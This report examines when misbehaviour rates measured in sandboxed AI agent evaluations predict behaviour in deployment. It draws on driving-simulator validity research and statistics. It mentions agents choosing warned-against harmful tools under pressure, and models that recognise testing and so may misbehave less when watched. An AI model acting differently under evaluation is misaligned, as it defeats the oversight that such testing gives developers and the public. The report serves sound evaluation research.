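# When Do Behaviours Measured in Sandboxed AI Evaluations Predict Behaviour in Deployment?

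## Sandboxed tests, real use and the comparison with driving simulators

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a language model, that acts over many steps by calling tools such as a web browser, a terminal or a customer database. Developers test agents before release in a sandbox, an environment where an agent's actions have no effect outside the test. They use the results to predict how the agent will behave in deployment, when users or staff give it real tasks and its actions have real effects. The prediction can fail because the sandbox differs from deployment in ways that may change what the agent does.

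Since at least the 1970s, researchers have faced the same difficulty in using driving simulators to draw conclusions about behaviour on the road. Their answer starts from a distinction Blaauw drew in 1982. A simulator has absolute validity if it gives the same numbers as the road, and relative validity if it gives the same order or the same differences between the things compared. It can have relative validity without absolute validity, and for many purposes relative validity is enough.

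### An agent that handles refunds

Suppose a retailer wants an agent to handle refund requests. The agent's model only produces text, so it relies on a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The scaffold sends the model the customer's message, the retailer's refund rules and a list of tools for looking up an order, issuing a refund or handing the case to a person. When the model writes a tool call, the scaffold executes it and returns the result. This repeats until the conversation ends.

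The choice of scaffold affects what a test measures. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) treats it as an open question whether an agent's behaviour follows from the bare model's answers. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, and warns against using direct queries alone to judge a model that will run as an agent. So the retailer should test the model inside the scaffold it intends to use.

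To test the agent, the retailer builds a copy of its shop with invented customers and orders. The copy's refund tool changes a row in a test database but moves no money. A second language model plays the customers. The retailer counts how often the agent issues a refund that the rules forbid. If the count is low enough, the retailer connects the agent to real accounts.

The retail half of *τ-bench* (2024), by Yao and colleagues, is a public test of this kind. It has a database of users, products and orders, and a rule that the agent may process a return or exchange on a delivered order only once, after the customer has explicitly agreed. According to *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), each task gives the simulated customer a goal and some constraints in plain language, and a program then compares the final database with the expected result and records a pass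 or a fail. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists failures that such tasks reveal, including giving wrong information, breaking policies and misunderstanding customers.

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) uses the word "sandbox" more broadly, for any controlled and instrumented test environment with a meaningful boundary, including supervised real-world trials. Its main point is that the boundary of an experiment determines which claims about deployment the evidence can support, and this applies to the narrower sense too. The refund sandbox leaves out payment systems that time out halfway through a transaction and customers who have read on a forum how to persuade the agent, so a low count of forbidden refunds is evidence about a shop without these problems.

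### Why drivers and agents go into artificial worlds

*The behavioral validity of dual-task driving performance* (Klüver, Herrigel and colleagues, 2015) gives the usual case for driving simulators, which is that the experimenter controls the whole scenario, can study dangerous situations, can repeat identical conditions as often as needed, gets more kinds of data and saves a good deal of money. *Comparing a driving simulator to the real road regarding distracted driving speed* (Knapper, Christoph and colleagues, 2015) adds that the simulator protects the experimenter and other traffic as well as the driver. Simulators are also useful for studying rare events. A researcher can't stage a child running out in front of a real driver who is on the phone, and might wait years for it to happen on an instrumented stretch of road.

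Agents are tested in sandboxes for much the same reasons. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) stresses that an agent in a sandbox can fail without irreversible harm, and that every agent can face the same task under the same conditions. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) notes that real human interaction at the scale of an evaluation is expensive and slow. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes re-running agent tasks with real tool access as potentially dangerous, and uses another language model to imitate the tools instead.

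AI agents are easier to test repeatedly than drivers. A person in a simulator gets tired, learns the controls and may feel sick, and few studies have more than a few dozen participants. The retailer can run the same model thousands of times and then deploy exactly that model. However, drivers' habits change slowly, while a developer may replace the model every few months, so evidence about how well a sandbox predicts behaviour in deployment can go out of date much faster.

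### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

A test can measure an agent's capability (what it can do when it tries) or its propensity (what it tends to do when it has the choice). The refund agent is capable of paying a forbidden refund if its refund tool accepts any order number. The retailer wants to know the agent's propensity, meaning how often it will pay one when a customer pleads, lies or asks twice.

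Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) built *PropensityBench* to separate the two. In each scenario, the researchers give an agent a task and tell it that either of two tools will complete it. One tool is safe. The other is harmful, and the instructions explicitly warn the agent not to use it. Because both tools need about the same skill, the choice between them reflects propensity. The safe tool then returns errors while the researchers add pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of resources, and record whether the agent switches to the harmful one.

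When Sehwag and colleagues gave the harmful tools harmless-sounding names but left their function and the warnings unchanged, the propensity score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. A developer building a sandbox might choose tool names without much thought. If names can change the measured rate this much, a rate from one environment is weak evidence about the rate in another.

Capability claims are more reliable than propensity claims, at least when the agent succeeds at the task. An agent that has broken into a test server can break into servers of that type. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the less a deployer knows about the conditions an agent will meet, the more its evaluation has to rely on capability. But most questions about misbehaviour are about propensity, and it is of little use to a retailer to know only that its agent can issue refunds.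 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines alignment itself as a propensity to use capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms.

### Three claims from one score

Suppose that in the sandbox, model A grants 5 forbidden refunds per 10,000 requests and model B grants 20. Before the retailer rewrote its instructions, model A granted 15. The retailer might use these numbers to support any of the following claims about real customers.

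- Model A misbehaves less than model B.
- The new instructions made model A safer.
- Model A misbehaves in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks.

The retailer can use the first claim to choose a supplier and the second to check whether a fix worked. The third concerns a risk threshold, the limit between acceptable and unacceptable risk, and a company or regulator might use it to decide whether to release the agent.

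Whether a sandbox is valid depends on the claim someone draws from it. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for AI evaluation in general, following a view widely held in educational and psychological testing. A test that fails to support a broad claim may still support a narrower one. The wider the gap between what is measured and what is claimed, the more evidence the claim needs.

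Each claim also needs a carefully chosen criterion, the real-world measurement that the test result is supposed to predict. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a smart-home simulator with real devices under a camera. The simulator reported no failures in the 240 light-switching trials, but the camera recorded 42 sub-second failures, which a check made after the lights had settled did not reveal. Whether the simulator was right depends on when "the light is off" has to be true. The retailer similarly has to choose whether to count a refund when the database records it or when the money reaches the customer's bank.

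### Fidelity, absolute validity and relative validity

Driving researchers distinguish a simulator's fidelity from its behavioural validity. Fidelity, also called physical validity, is how closely the simulator resembles a real car on a real road, including the cabin layout, the vehicle dynamics and the picture on the screens. Behavioural validity is how closely people's driving in the simulator matches their driving on the road. Most researchers regard behavioural validity as more important, according to Klüver and colleagues, and greater fidelity does not always increase it. In work they cite on simulators that move sideways to imitate cornering forces, reproducing 60 to 70% of the real motion gave better results than reproducing all of it. For the retailer, fidelity would be how closely the copied shop matches the real one, and behavioural validity would be whether the agent pays forbidden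 refunds in the copy as it does in the real shop.

Absolute and relative validity are kinds of behavioural validity. Knapper and colleagues illustrate them with a hypothetical driver who is suddenly blindfolded. If the driver brakes both in the simulator and on the road, the simulator has relative validity for that effect, but it lacks absolute validity if the driver brakes harder in one than in the other.

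Researchers disagree about what relative validity requires. Blaauw required only that differences between conditions have the same order and direction in the simulator as on the road. Several later authors, including Klüver and colleagues, also require the differences to be the same size. Both versions are useful for agents. Here, weak relative validity means that the test environment preserves the order of the things compared, and strong relative validity means that it also preserves the size of the differences between them.

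The refund figures show how a result can meet one of the three standards and fail another. In the sandbox, the gap between the models is 15 per 10,000, and the retailer's limit is 10 per 10,000 (1 in 1,000). The table gives four hypothetical outcomes of using the models with real customers.

| Forbidden refunds per 10,000 real requests | Model A | Model B | A better than B? | Gap still 15? | A below the limit? |
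|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the sandbox (absolute validity) | 5 | 20 | yes | yes | yes |
| Both rates 10 higher (relative validity, strong form) | 15 | 30 | yes | yes | no |
| A 10 higher, B 2 lower (relative validity, weak form) | 15 | 18 | yes | no | no |
| A 20 higher, B 8 lower (neither) | 25 | 12 | no | no | no |

In the second row, moving from sandbox to shop adds the same amount to both models' rates. A shift shared by everything being compared is called an offset. It cancels when the retailer subtracts one model's rate from the other's, so it doesn't affect the comparison, but it can change whether a model meets a fixed threshold. In the last two rows, the shift differs between the models, and the part that differs is called the interaction. A small interaction changes the measured gap between the models, and a large enough one reverses their order.

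So the claim that A misbehaves less than B requires the weak form of relative validity. If the retailer wants to say how much less, perhaps because A costs more, it needs the strong form. The claim about the new instructions also compares two versions of one agent, and is closest to a typical driving experiment, in which the same people drive with and without a phone call. Klüver and colleagues note that relative validity is usually enough for such experiments. They reserve absolute validity for studies that must produce a number, such as how much warning a driver needs before taking over from an automated system, or the point at which a driver-assistance system should intervene. The claim that an agent misbehaves in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks therefore requires absolute validity.

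A comparison is only as reliable as the match between the conditions, so *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) calls for testing candidate models with matched environments and external conditions. Even then, a fix can work only in the sandbox. If the retailer had tuned its new instructions on the invented customers, the agent might have improved only with those customers.

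The threshold claim does not always require absolute validity. If the retailer had good reason to believe that its sandbox overstates misbehaviour, a sandbox rate below the limit would be reassuring even if it were inaccurate. But the direction of the error is often unclear. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, observe that developers generally choose test prompts because they are difficult, severe or adversarial, which should raise measured rates above those in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested or its stated belief that it is, may lower them. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* treats it as a threat to any conclusion about real-world behaviour.

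### Earlier uses of the idea in AI research

Parts of this distinction already exist in AI research under other names. The closest match is in OpenAI's work on deployment simulation, which replays past real conversations with an unreleased model and counts the model's misbehaviour. OpenAI scores the method separately on directional accuracy (whether it correctly predicted that a behaviour would become more or less common) and rate calibration (how close the predicted rates were to the real ones). Directional accuracy resembles the weak form of relative validity, and rate calibration resembles absolute validity.

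The distinction between relative and absolute validity also applies to robot simulators. *SimFoundry* (2026) reports the correlation between simulated and real scores, along with a statistic that penalises a simulator for ranking robot control programs in the wrong order. Neither establishes absolute validity, since a simulator that scored every program 20 points too low could still get a perfect result on both. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a real example, a learned video simulator that captured the relative performance of Google's Gemini Robotics programs in unfamiliar conditions but underestimated how often they succeeded.

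*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) also looks to transport, aerospace and pharmaceutical engineering for lessons about testing AI. This report argues for applying Blaauw's distinction to sandboxed agents and sorting claims about agents by the kind of validity they need.

Strictly speaking, as Knapper and colleagues acknowledge, researchers would have to validate every driving simulator separately for every task, which would remove most of the savings and safety that justified using a simulator. Sandboxed AI evaluations have the same problem. A retailer that tested its agent on real customers to check the sandbox's accuracy would already have deployed the agent. Any practical method therefore has to measure a limited number of cases in both settings and use them to draw conclusions about cases that nobody has measured in deployment.

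## How absolute and relative validity are measured

Suppose several models each have one misbehaviour rate in a sandbox and another in deployment. Researchers who study driving analyse data of this kind with a standard statistical method that separates the offset from the interaction.

### Offset and interaction

Write y(i, e) for the rate of model i in environment e. Any table of such rates splits into four parts:

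y(i, e) = m + a(i) + o(e) + g(i, e)

Here m is the mean of all the rates, and a(i) is how far model i's average rate is from m. The offset o(e) is how far environment e's average rate is from m, and the interaction g(i, e) is the remainder.

In one of the refund outcomes above, model A went from 5 forbidden refunds per 10,000 requests in the sandbox to 15 in the real shop, while model B went from 20 to 18. The overall mean is 14.5. Model A averages 10 and model B averages 19, so their effects are −4.5 and +4.5. The sandbox averages 12.5 and the shop 16.5, so their offsets are −2 and +2. Adding the overall mean, model A's effect and each offset gives 8 in the sandbox and 12 in the shop. Model A's actual figures were 5 and 15, so its interaction terms are −3 in the sandbox and +3 in the shop. Model B's are +3 and −3.

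Moving from sandbox to shop therefore raises both models' rates by 4, the change in offset, while the interaction adds 6 to model A's rate and subtracts 6 from model B's. The change in offset is the same for both models and doesn't affect the difference between them, so the interaction alone shrinks the gap from 15 to 3.

If every g is zero, every gap is the same size in both environments, which is strong relative validity. If the offsets are also zero, the rates are the same too, which is absolute validity. Klüver and colleagues use this rule and credit it to a 2010 paper by Wang and colleagues.

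Real data never give an interaction of exactly zero, so researchers have to decide how small an interaction they will accept. Klüver and colleagues calculate what share of the variation in their results comes from the driver's task, from the environment and from the interaction between them. Each share depends on how much the other factors vary. Some of their tasks took far longer than others, so the choice of task accounted for about 95% of the variation in completion time and the environment for very little. On that basis they thought it justifiable to claim absolute validity for three simulators, although drivers took 11 to 14% longer in them than on the road. A developer could make a sandbox look valid in the same way by including one very badly behaved model in the comparison.

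### Equal order or equal differences

Blaauw's weaker requirement, that the order stay the same, allows some interaction. Two models keep their order if the difference between their shifts is smaller than the gap between them in the sandbox, or if it widens that gap. Model A's shift was +10 and model B's was −2, a difference of 12, which narrowed the gap from 15 to 3 but left the order unchanged.

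Researchers don't always apply the definition they give. Knapper and colleagues say relative validity requires changes in the same direction and of comparable size, but then infer it from direction alone. *Comparison of Real and Simulated Driving for a Static Driving Simulator* reports relative validity for some measures, although a traffic-light assistant reduced speeding and fuel use less on the road than in the simulator. Readers have to check the numbers in a driving paper to find out which version of "relative validity" it uses.

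Agreement on direction is weak evidence when there are only two conditions, because a simulator unrelated to the road would still get the direction right half the time. Equal differences are much less likely to arise by chance, and they let a user apply the size of a simulated effect to the road. But a choice between two suppliers at the same price depends only on their order, so a sandbox that ranks them correctly is still useful for that choice even if it gets the size of the gap wrong.

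### Three models in four possible deployments

Three hypothetical models, X, Y and Z, misbehave in 20%, 10% and 5% of sandbox tasks. The developer releases a model if it misbehaves in fewer than 1% of real tasks. The table shows four possible outcomes in deployment.

| Deployment | X | Y | Z | Same order? | Same differences? | Same ratios? | Truly below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rates | 20% | 10% | 5% | yes | yes | yes | none |
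| Ratios kept | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | yes | no | yes | Z |
| Order kept only | 2% | 1.5% | 0.2% | yes | no | no | Z |
| Order reversed | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | no | no | no | X |

If the developer applies its rule directly to the sandbox rates, it releases no model. This is the right decision when the deployment rates are the same. In the other three cases, it holds back a model that would have met the limit.

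When the ratios hold, the developer can correct the rule by changing its limit. Every deployment rate is a tenth of the sandbox rate, so a limit of 1% in deployment corresponds to 10% in the sandbox, and model Z passes. The developer needs to know the factor of ten, and can learn it only by measuring a model in both settings.

When only the models' order carries over to deployment, that correction gives wrong numbers. A developer that had measured only model X in deployment would see a tenfold drop and expect rates of 1% from Y and 0.5% from Z. The true rates are 1.5% and 0.2%, so the developer would still be right to prefer Z.

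In the reversed case, any limit on the sandbox rate that lets X through also lets through the two worse models. A developer that dropped the 1% rule and released the model with the lowest sandbox rate would pick Z, the worst of the three in real use.

### Raw and logarithmic scales

Whether the case with equal ratios has strong relative validity depends on the scale. It lacks strong relative validity on the raw scale, where there is a large interaction because the three models shift by different amounts (−18, −9 and −4.5 percentage points). The gap between X and Y shrinks from 10 points to 1, and the gap between Y and Z from 5 points to 0.5.

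Logarithms turn ratios into differences. The base-10 logarithms of 20, 10 and 5 are 1.30, 1.00 and 0.70, and those of 2, 1 and 0.5 are 0.30, 0 and −0.30. Every model's logarithm falls by exactly 1, so on the log scale the interaction disappears and only an offset remains.

This is a general problem with interactions. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* calls some interactions removable, meaning that they appear or disappear with the choice of scale, and notes that this matters for yes-or-no outcomes and bounded scales, among other situations. In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) argued that when psychologists measure the probability of a response, it is interesting only as a reflection of something underlying it, so a researcher has to specify how the two are related before drawing conclusions.

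Klüver and colleagues took logarithms of all three driving measures because the raw values did not fit the assumptions of their statistical model. They defined relative validity in terms of equal differences, but the logarithms meant they tested something closer to equal ratios. Under this test, a phone task that makes a driver weave 20% more on the road should also make the driver weave 20% more in the simulator, whatever the starting level.

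A good reason to prefer ratios to raw differences for misbehaviour rates is that subtracting the same amount from every rate can push low ones below zero. In the second deployment the average shift is −10.5 points, and if all three models had shifted by that amount, model Z would misbehave in −5.5% of tasks. Ratios can also produce impossible rates, since a tenfold rise would put model X at 200%.

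Statisticians often avoid both limits by using the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the rate divided by one minus the rate. A small interaction reappears on that scale, because the odds of misbehaviour fall by factors of 12.3, 11.0 and 10.5 for X, Y and Z. Several scales are defensible, so a developer should pick one before seeing the deployment data. Otherwise it can try them all and report the one on which the interaction looks smallest.

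Which scale to use usually depends on the decision being made. A retailer that loses money on each forbidden refund cares about raw differences. Replacing model Y with model Z prevents 50 bad outcomes per 1,000 tasks in the sandbox but only 5 in the second deployment, which may not save enough to cover the cost of switching. A developer that wants to know whether a fix halves misbehaviour needs only the ratio. Changing the scale cannot correct the reversed order in the fourth deployment, because logarithms and log-odds both rise whenever the rate rises.

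### Measuring agreement about order

For more than a few models, researchers summarise how closely two rankings agree with a rank correlation, which ranges from −1 (complete reversal) to 1 (the same order). *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) uses the two common kinds of rank correlation.

Kendall's τ compares how two environments rank each pair of models. A pair is concordant if both environments rank the same model higher, and discordant if they rank different models higher. Without ties, τ is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. The share of concordant pairs is then (τ + 1)/2, so a τ of 0.8 means that 90% of pairs are concordant.

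Spearman's ρ is the ordinary correlation coefficient calculated on ranks instead of scores. Without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Because the formula squares these differences, a single model whose two ranks are far apart has a large effect on ρ.

If a sandbox evaluation ranks five models and the best two swap places in deployment, one of the ten pairs is in the wrong order, so τ is 0.8 and ρ is 0.9. If instead the best model in the sandbox is the worst in deployment and the other four keep their order, four pairs are wrong, so τ is 0.2 and ρ is 0. Ndzomga points out that ρ tends to be higher than τ for the same agreement, as in the first example, but one badly misjudged model can push it below τ. Developers should worry about that kind of error, so it makes sense to report both.

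In the example with X, Y and Z, both numbers equal 1 for each of the first three deployments, whatever the level. Ndzomga measures level separately with R². It is 1 when predictions are perfect, 0 when they do no better than guessing the average every time, and negative when they do worse. If the developer used the sandbox rates as predictions for the second deployment, R² would be about −364, even though the rank correlation is perfect.

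The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between scores is unaffected by a constant stretch or a constant shift, so it too is exactly 1 in the second deployment. In *Validation of the Static Load Test for Event Detection During Hands-Free Conversation*, Young, Angell and colleagues report both the correlation and the more useful fitted line. They timed how quickly people pressed a pedal when a light came on, in a laboratory and on a public highway, across 18 segments of phone tasks. The correlation was 0.90, and the fitted line was road time = 0.966 × laboratory time − 10.8 milliseconds. A laboratory time of 700 milliseconds therefore corresponds to about 665 on the road, a small offset with almost no stretch.

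Their data also show how much a few extreme cases can raise a correlation. Four of the 18 segments involved pressing a button to answer the phone, and these had by far the longest reaction times. Without them, the correlation fell to 0.71. Similarly, a sandbox will look better at ranking models if one of them is an old model that everyone already knows is bad.

Ranking a few models correctly is weak evidence that a sandbox predicts deployment behaviour. A sandbox with no relation to deployment would put three models in the right order 1 time in 6, and four models 1 time in 24. It would rank four models with at most one neighbouring pair swapped 1 time in 6. A chance match becomes more likely if a developer builds several sandboxes and reports the best. Among ten unrelated sandboxes, the chance that at least one ranks four models perfectly is about 35%.

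Sampling error can also make a good sandbox look bad. Suppose two models truly misbehave in 3% and 5% of tasks in both environments, and the developer runs each model on 400 tasks in each environment. The sandbox and deployment results will rank the models differently about 1 time in 7. A ranking should therefore include confidence intervals for the gaps between models, and models whose gap could easily be zero should count as tied.

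### Why "no significant difference" does not establish absolute validity

*Beyond Basics* says that researchers recognise absolute validity when there are no statistical differences between behaviour in the simulator and in the real world. In *Establishing driving simulator validity*, Himmels, Weigl and colleagues (2024) found that most of the studies they reviewed had inferred validity in this way, from non-significant results.

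The inference is wrong, because a test can fail to find a difference for lack of data. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 12 of 400 sandbox tasks (3%) and 20 of 400 deployment tasks (5%). If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about 15% of the time. This p-value of 0.15 is above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the difference is not statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.7 to 4.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with equal rates and also with a deployment rate nearly 5 points higher than the sandbox rate.

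The table keeps the rates at 3% and 5% and changes only the number of tasks.

| Tasks in each environment | Misbehaviour in sandbox and deployment | p-value | 95% interval for the difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 and 5 | 0.47 | −3.4 to 7.4 |
| 400 | 12 and 20 | 0.15 | −0.7 to 4.7 |
| 4,000 | 120 and 200 | below 0.001 | 1.1 to 2.9 |

The "no significant difference" standard is wrong because it rewards developers for collecting less data. It gives the developer that ran 100 tasks the strongest case for absolute validity and the one that ran 4,000 no case at all. In *Improving Inferences About Null Effects With Bayes Factors And Equivalence Tests*, Lakens, McLatchie and colleagues make the general point that it is neither logically nor statistically correct to conclude from a non-significant test that an effect is absent.

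The same problem is worse for relative validity, because an interaction is a difference between differences and so has more sampling error. With two models, 400 tasks per model in each environment, and rates near 4%, the 95% interval for the change in the gap between models from one environment to the other is ±3.8 percentage points, so a study of this size would miss most interactions that matter.

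*Comparing treatment effects of oral THC on simulated and on-the-road driving performance* (Veldstra, Bosker and colleagues, 2015) shows what this can hide. The study gave 24 drivers a placebo and two doses of dronabinol, a medicinal form of the active compound in cannabis, and measured how much they weaved within their lane. The lower dose added 1.4 centimetres to the weaving measure on the road and 0.9 in the simulator. The higher dose added 2.5 on the road and 3.0 in the simulator. The interaction between drug and environment was not significant (p = 0.74), so by the usual rule the simulator had relative validity.

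Yet the lower dose had a significant effect on the road and not in the simulator, so a researcher using only the simulator would have missed it. Veldstra and colleagues think the main reason is that drivers varied more in the simulator, which made a real effect harder to detect. They acknowledge that non-significant results are weak evidence, and for absolute validity they also require the estimated effect of the environment to be very small. That helps, but an estimate from 24 people is uncertain, and even a small one can have a wide confidence interval.

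### Equivalence tests

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first fixes a margin, the largest difference that would make no practical difference to the decision. The test then starts from the assumption that the true difference is at least as large as the margin, and the data have to overturn it. In the usual version, the researcher concludes that the two environments are equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. (It is 90% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end.)

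With a margin of 2 points, the agent with 12 and 20 cases in 400 fails the equivalence test, because the 90% interval for the difference runs from −0.3 to 4.3 points. The interval also includes zero, so 400 tasks were too few to show whether the two rates are equivalent or different.

Suppose an agent misbehaves in 120 of 4,000 sandbox tasks (3%) and 160 of 4,000 deployment tasks (4%). The difference is significant (p = 0.015), so the sandbox would fail the older standard for absolute validity. But the 90% interval for the difference runs from 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points, which is inside the margin, so the developer has good evidence that the rates differ by less than the amount it cares about.

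Himmels, Weigl and colleagues recommend equivalence tests or Bayes factors, as do Lakens and colleagues. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses, such as equal rates and different rates, predict the data. It can favour either hypothesis, and a value near 1 means the data are inconclusive.

The result depends on the margin, so the developer has to choose it before seeing the results. Otherwise, it could widen the margin until the sandbox passes. For a release threshold, a natural choice is the distance between the sandbox rate and the limit. If the limit is 1% and the sandbox rate is 0.5%, the margin has to be 0.5 points. A margin of 2 points would be useless, since it would allow a deployment rate of 2.4%. With a margin of 0.5 points, even if the true rate is 0.5% in both environments, the developer needs about 3,400 tasks in each for an 80% chance of passing. If it only wants to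 rule out a deployment rate that is too high, it can use one of the two one-sided tests, which needs about 2,500 tasks in each environment.

Drug researchers sometimes use a well-understood harm as a benchmark. Veldstra and colleagues compared the effect of dronabinol with the effect of a blood alcohol level of 0.5 grams per litre, as measured in earlier studies on the road and in the simulator. Their test is a poor model for sandboxes because it treats a drug effect as relevant if the confidence interval includes the alcohol benchmark, and noisy data widen the interval. But the benchmark itself is a good idea. A retailer, for example, could set its margin by the rate at which its human staff pay forbidden refunds.

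In *Practical Considerations Towards a Common Understanding of Driving Simulator Validity*, Himmels, Fischer and colleagues (2024) advise researchers to choose how much uncertainty to accept according to the risk attached to the decision.

Equivalence tests also work for strong relative validity, with a margin for how much the gap between two models (or their ratio, on a log scale) may change between environments. Weak relative validity instead requires the interval for the gap to lie entirely above zero in both environments or entirely below zero in both.

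### When every model scores zero

None of these methods works if the measure has hit a floor. Suppose X, Y and Z all misbehave in 0 of 400 sandbox tasks. There is no order to compare with deployment, a rank correlation is undefined, and so is the logarithm of zero. If the deployment count is zero as well, the two environments agree perfectly, but a sandbox in which misbehaviour was impossible would agree just as well. (How high the true rate might still be after a count of zero is a separate problem, and a serious one for rare events.)

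Ceiling effects cause the same problem. Veldstra and colleagues also measured how closely a driver's speed changes followed those of a car in front, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The averages were between 0.87 and 0.93 in every condition, and the drug had no significant effect in the simulator or on the road. Veldstra and colleagues count this as relative correspondence, but it is weak support at best, because there was no significant effect on the road for the simulator to reproduce.

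One remedy is to use a finer measure. An industry guideline recommends counting how often drivers leave their lane, but this never happened in 87% of Klüver and colleagues' observations, so they measured how much the car's position varied within the lane. A developer might likewise count how often an agent starts to fill in a forbidden refund, whether or not it issues the refund. But the developer cares about the refunds that are issued, and the finer measure may not predict those well. In the driving data, lane departures and variation in position correlated at 0.66, so each accounts for less than half the variation in the other. A sandbox could therefore be valid for refunds the agent starts and still be wrong about the ones it issues.

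### Comparing conditions and comparing subjects

A simulator can be good at comparing tasks but poor at comparing people. Young and colleagues distinguish the two. They wanted to improve the design of in-car devices, so they averaged over drivers and calculated correlations across tasks. Deciding whether a particular patient is fit to drive requires a correlation across drivers. They cite a 2003 study of 129 older drivers by Lee and colleagues, which found a correlation of 0.72 after combining many measures into one index.

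Comparing people is usually harder than comparing tasks, as the offset and interaction model explains. Drivers react differently to a simulator, perhaps because one feels sick or another has played racing games for years. If this shifts a driver's scores on two tasks by the same amount, the shift cancels when the tasks are compared. It doesn't cancel between drivers, so it becomes part of the interaction and can put them in the wrong order. Groeger and Murphy, in *Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions*, found that harder scenarios had the expected effects in their simulators, but individual drivers' scores there barely correlated with the errors an examiner recorded on the road.

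A study's design limits which of these claims it can test. Klüver and colleagues used a different group of about 50 drivers in each environment, so they could compare tasks but could not test whether a driver who did badly in a simulator would also do badly on the road.

For agents, changing the instructions is like changing the task, and changing the model is like changing the driver. In the retailer's sandbox, the new instructions cut model A's forbidden refunds from 15 to 5 per 10,000. Suppose that real customers add 10 to model A's rate under either set of instructions and take 2 from model B's. Model A's rate then falls from 25 to 15 in the shop, so the improvement is still 10. But its rate, which was 15 below model B's in the sandbox, is only 3 below it in the shop. The retailer can trust the comparison between instructions if real customers change model A's rate by the same amount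 under both sets. To trust the comparison between models to the same degree, it would need real customers to change both models' rates by the same amount, which it has much less reason to expect.

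## What driving-simulator studies found

Simulator studies most commonly find that average measurements differ from those on the road but change in much the same way when conditions change. Wheaton and colleagues found this as early as 1966, when they compared overtaking and car-following in a simulator and on the road while altering the lighting or the tail-lights of the car in front. In *Driving simulator validation studies*, Blana (1996) reviewed this experiment and many later ones, and found that even studies of a single simulator often reach different conclusions about which measures are valid.

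### Speed and lane-keeping

In the 1982 study that introduced absolute and relative validity, Blaauw compared experienced and inexperienced drivers in an instrumented car and in a simulator at TNO, a Dutch research institute. Speed control had both kinds of validity, but lane-keeping had only relative validity. Experienced drivers held a steadier line than inexperienced ones both on the road and in the simulator, but drivers weaved more in the simulator. Blaauw attributed this to their poorer sense of the car's sideways movement there.

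TNO's simulator had done worse a few years earlier. Blaauw, van der Horst and Godthelp (1978), in *De voertuigsimulator van IZF TNO*, compared it with a real car on a straight motorway and found that lane-keeping lacked even relative validity. They advised correcting the simulator's vehicle dynamics before further comparisons. By 1995 TNO had a new simulator that used computer graphics instead of a scale model. Kappé and Korteling repeated the 1982 experiment on it and found that lane-keeping no longer differed from that on the road. TNO therefore got three different answers to the same question in 17 years, and each may have been right for the equipment used at the time.

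How well the simulator matched the road also depended on the driving task. Tenkink, also at TNO, placed obstacles beside the road and found that drivers slowed down when the obstacles were closer, both on the road and in the simulator. But they drove slightly faster in the simulator, so Blaauw's finding of absolute validity for speed did not hold for this task. In another TNO comparison, drivers took sharp simulated bends at speeds that would have been impossible on a real road. Blana concludes that a finding of validity for the TNO simulator applies only to similar studies using the same measures.

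Sometimes simulators did not reproduce even the relative effects found on the road. Kaptein and colleagues studied how much time drivers left before a collision when they braked for an obstacle. On the road, the shortest time drivers accepted was the same at every approach speed, but in the simulator it increased with speed. A researcher who had only the simulator data would have wrongly concluded that approach speed affects how much time drivers leave on the road.

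Route choices carried over better. *Driving simulator validity*, a survey of work at TNO and elsewhere, reports that mid-level simulators generally have absolute validity for route choice but only relative validity for speed and lateral control. A plausible reason is that a simulator can reproduce the text of a traffic sign exactly, while steering depends on sights and forces that it reproduces only in part.

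Harms, at the Swedish institute VTI, compared speed and lane position more directly. She averaged drivers' speed over every 5 metres of a route and correlated the resulting profiles. The correlation was 0.97 between profiles from the same setting (road or simulator) and 0.87 between profiles from different settings. For lane position the figures were 0.93 and 0.49. The same-setting correlation is roughly the best a simulator could achieve, since profiles from the road match each other no better than that. Speed came close to this limit but lane position fell far short of it, so measurement noise cannot explain the poor match. Before blaming a sandbox for a low correlation, developers could run the same check on agents by splitting the deployment data in half and measuring how well one half predicts the other.

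In *Perceptual Countermeasures*, Fildes, Godley and colleagues tested whether a simulator could be used to evaluate road markings that make drivers slow down. Twenty-four people drove an instrumented car and a similar group of 20 drove the simulator, on roads with and without rumble strips before stop signs and bends. Drivers reacted to the strips in very similar ways in both settings, but they generally drove faster in the car and slowed down more for the strips in the simulator. A highway engineer could therefore trust the simulator to show that the strips work, but would overestimate how much they slow real traffic.

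The gap between simulator and road can also depend on how freely drivers can choose their speed. *Driving simulator for speed research on two-lane rural roads* (2008) compared the speeds of 40 simulator drivers with real traffic at 11 sites on a road near Rome. Speeds matched at nine sites. At the other two, where the road was easy to drive, people drove significantly faster in the simulator, averaging 94 km/h or more. The paper attributes this to a different perception of risk. A difficult bend limits how fast anyone can drive, but on an easy stretch drivers can choose to go faster in a simulator because a crash there can't hurt them.

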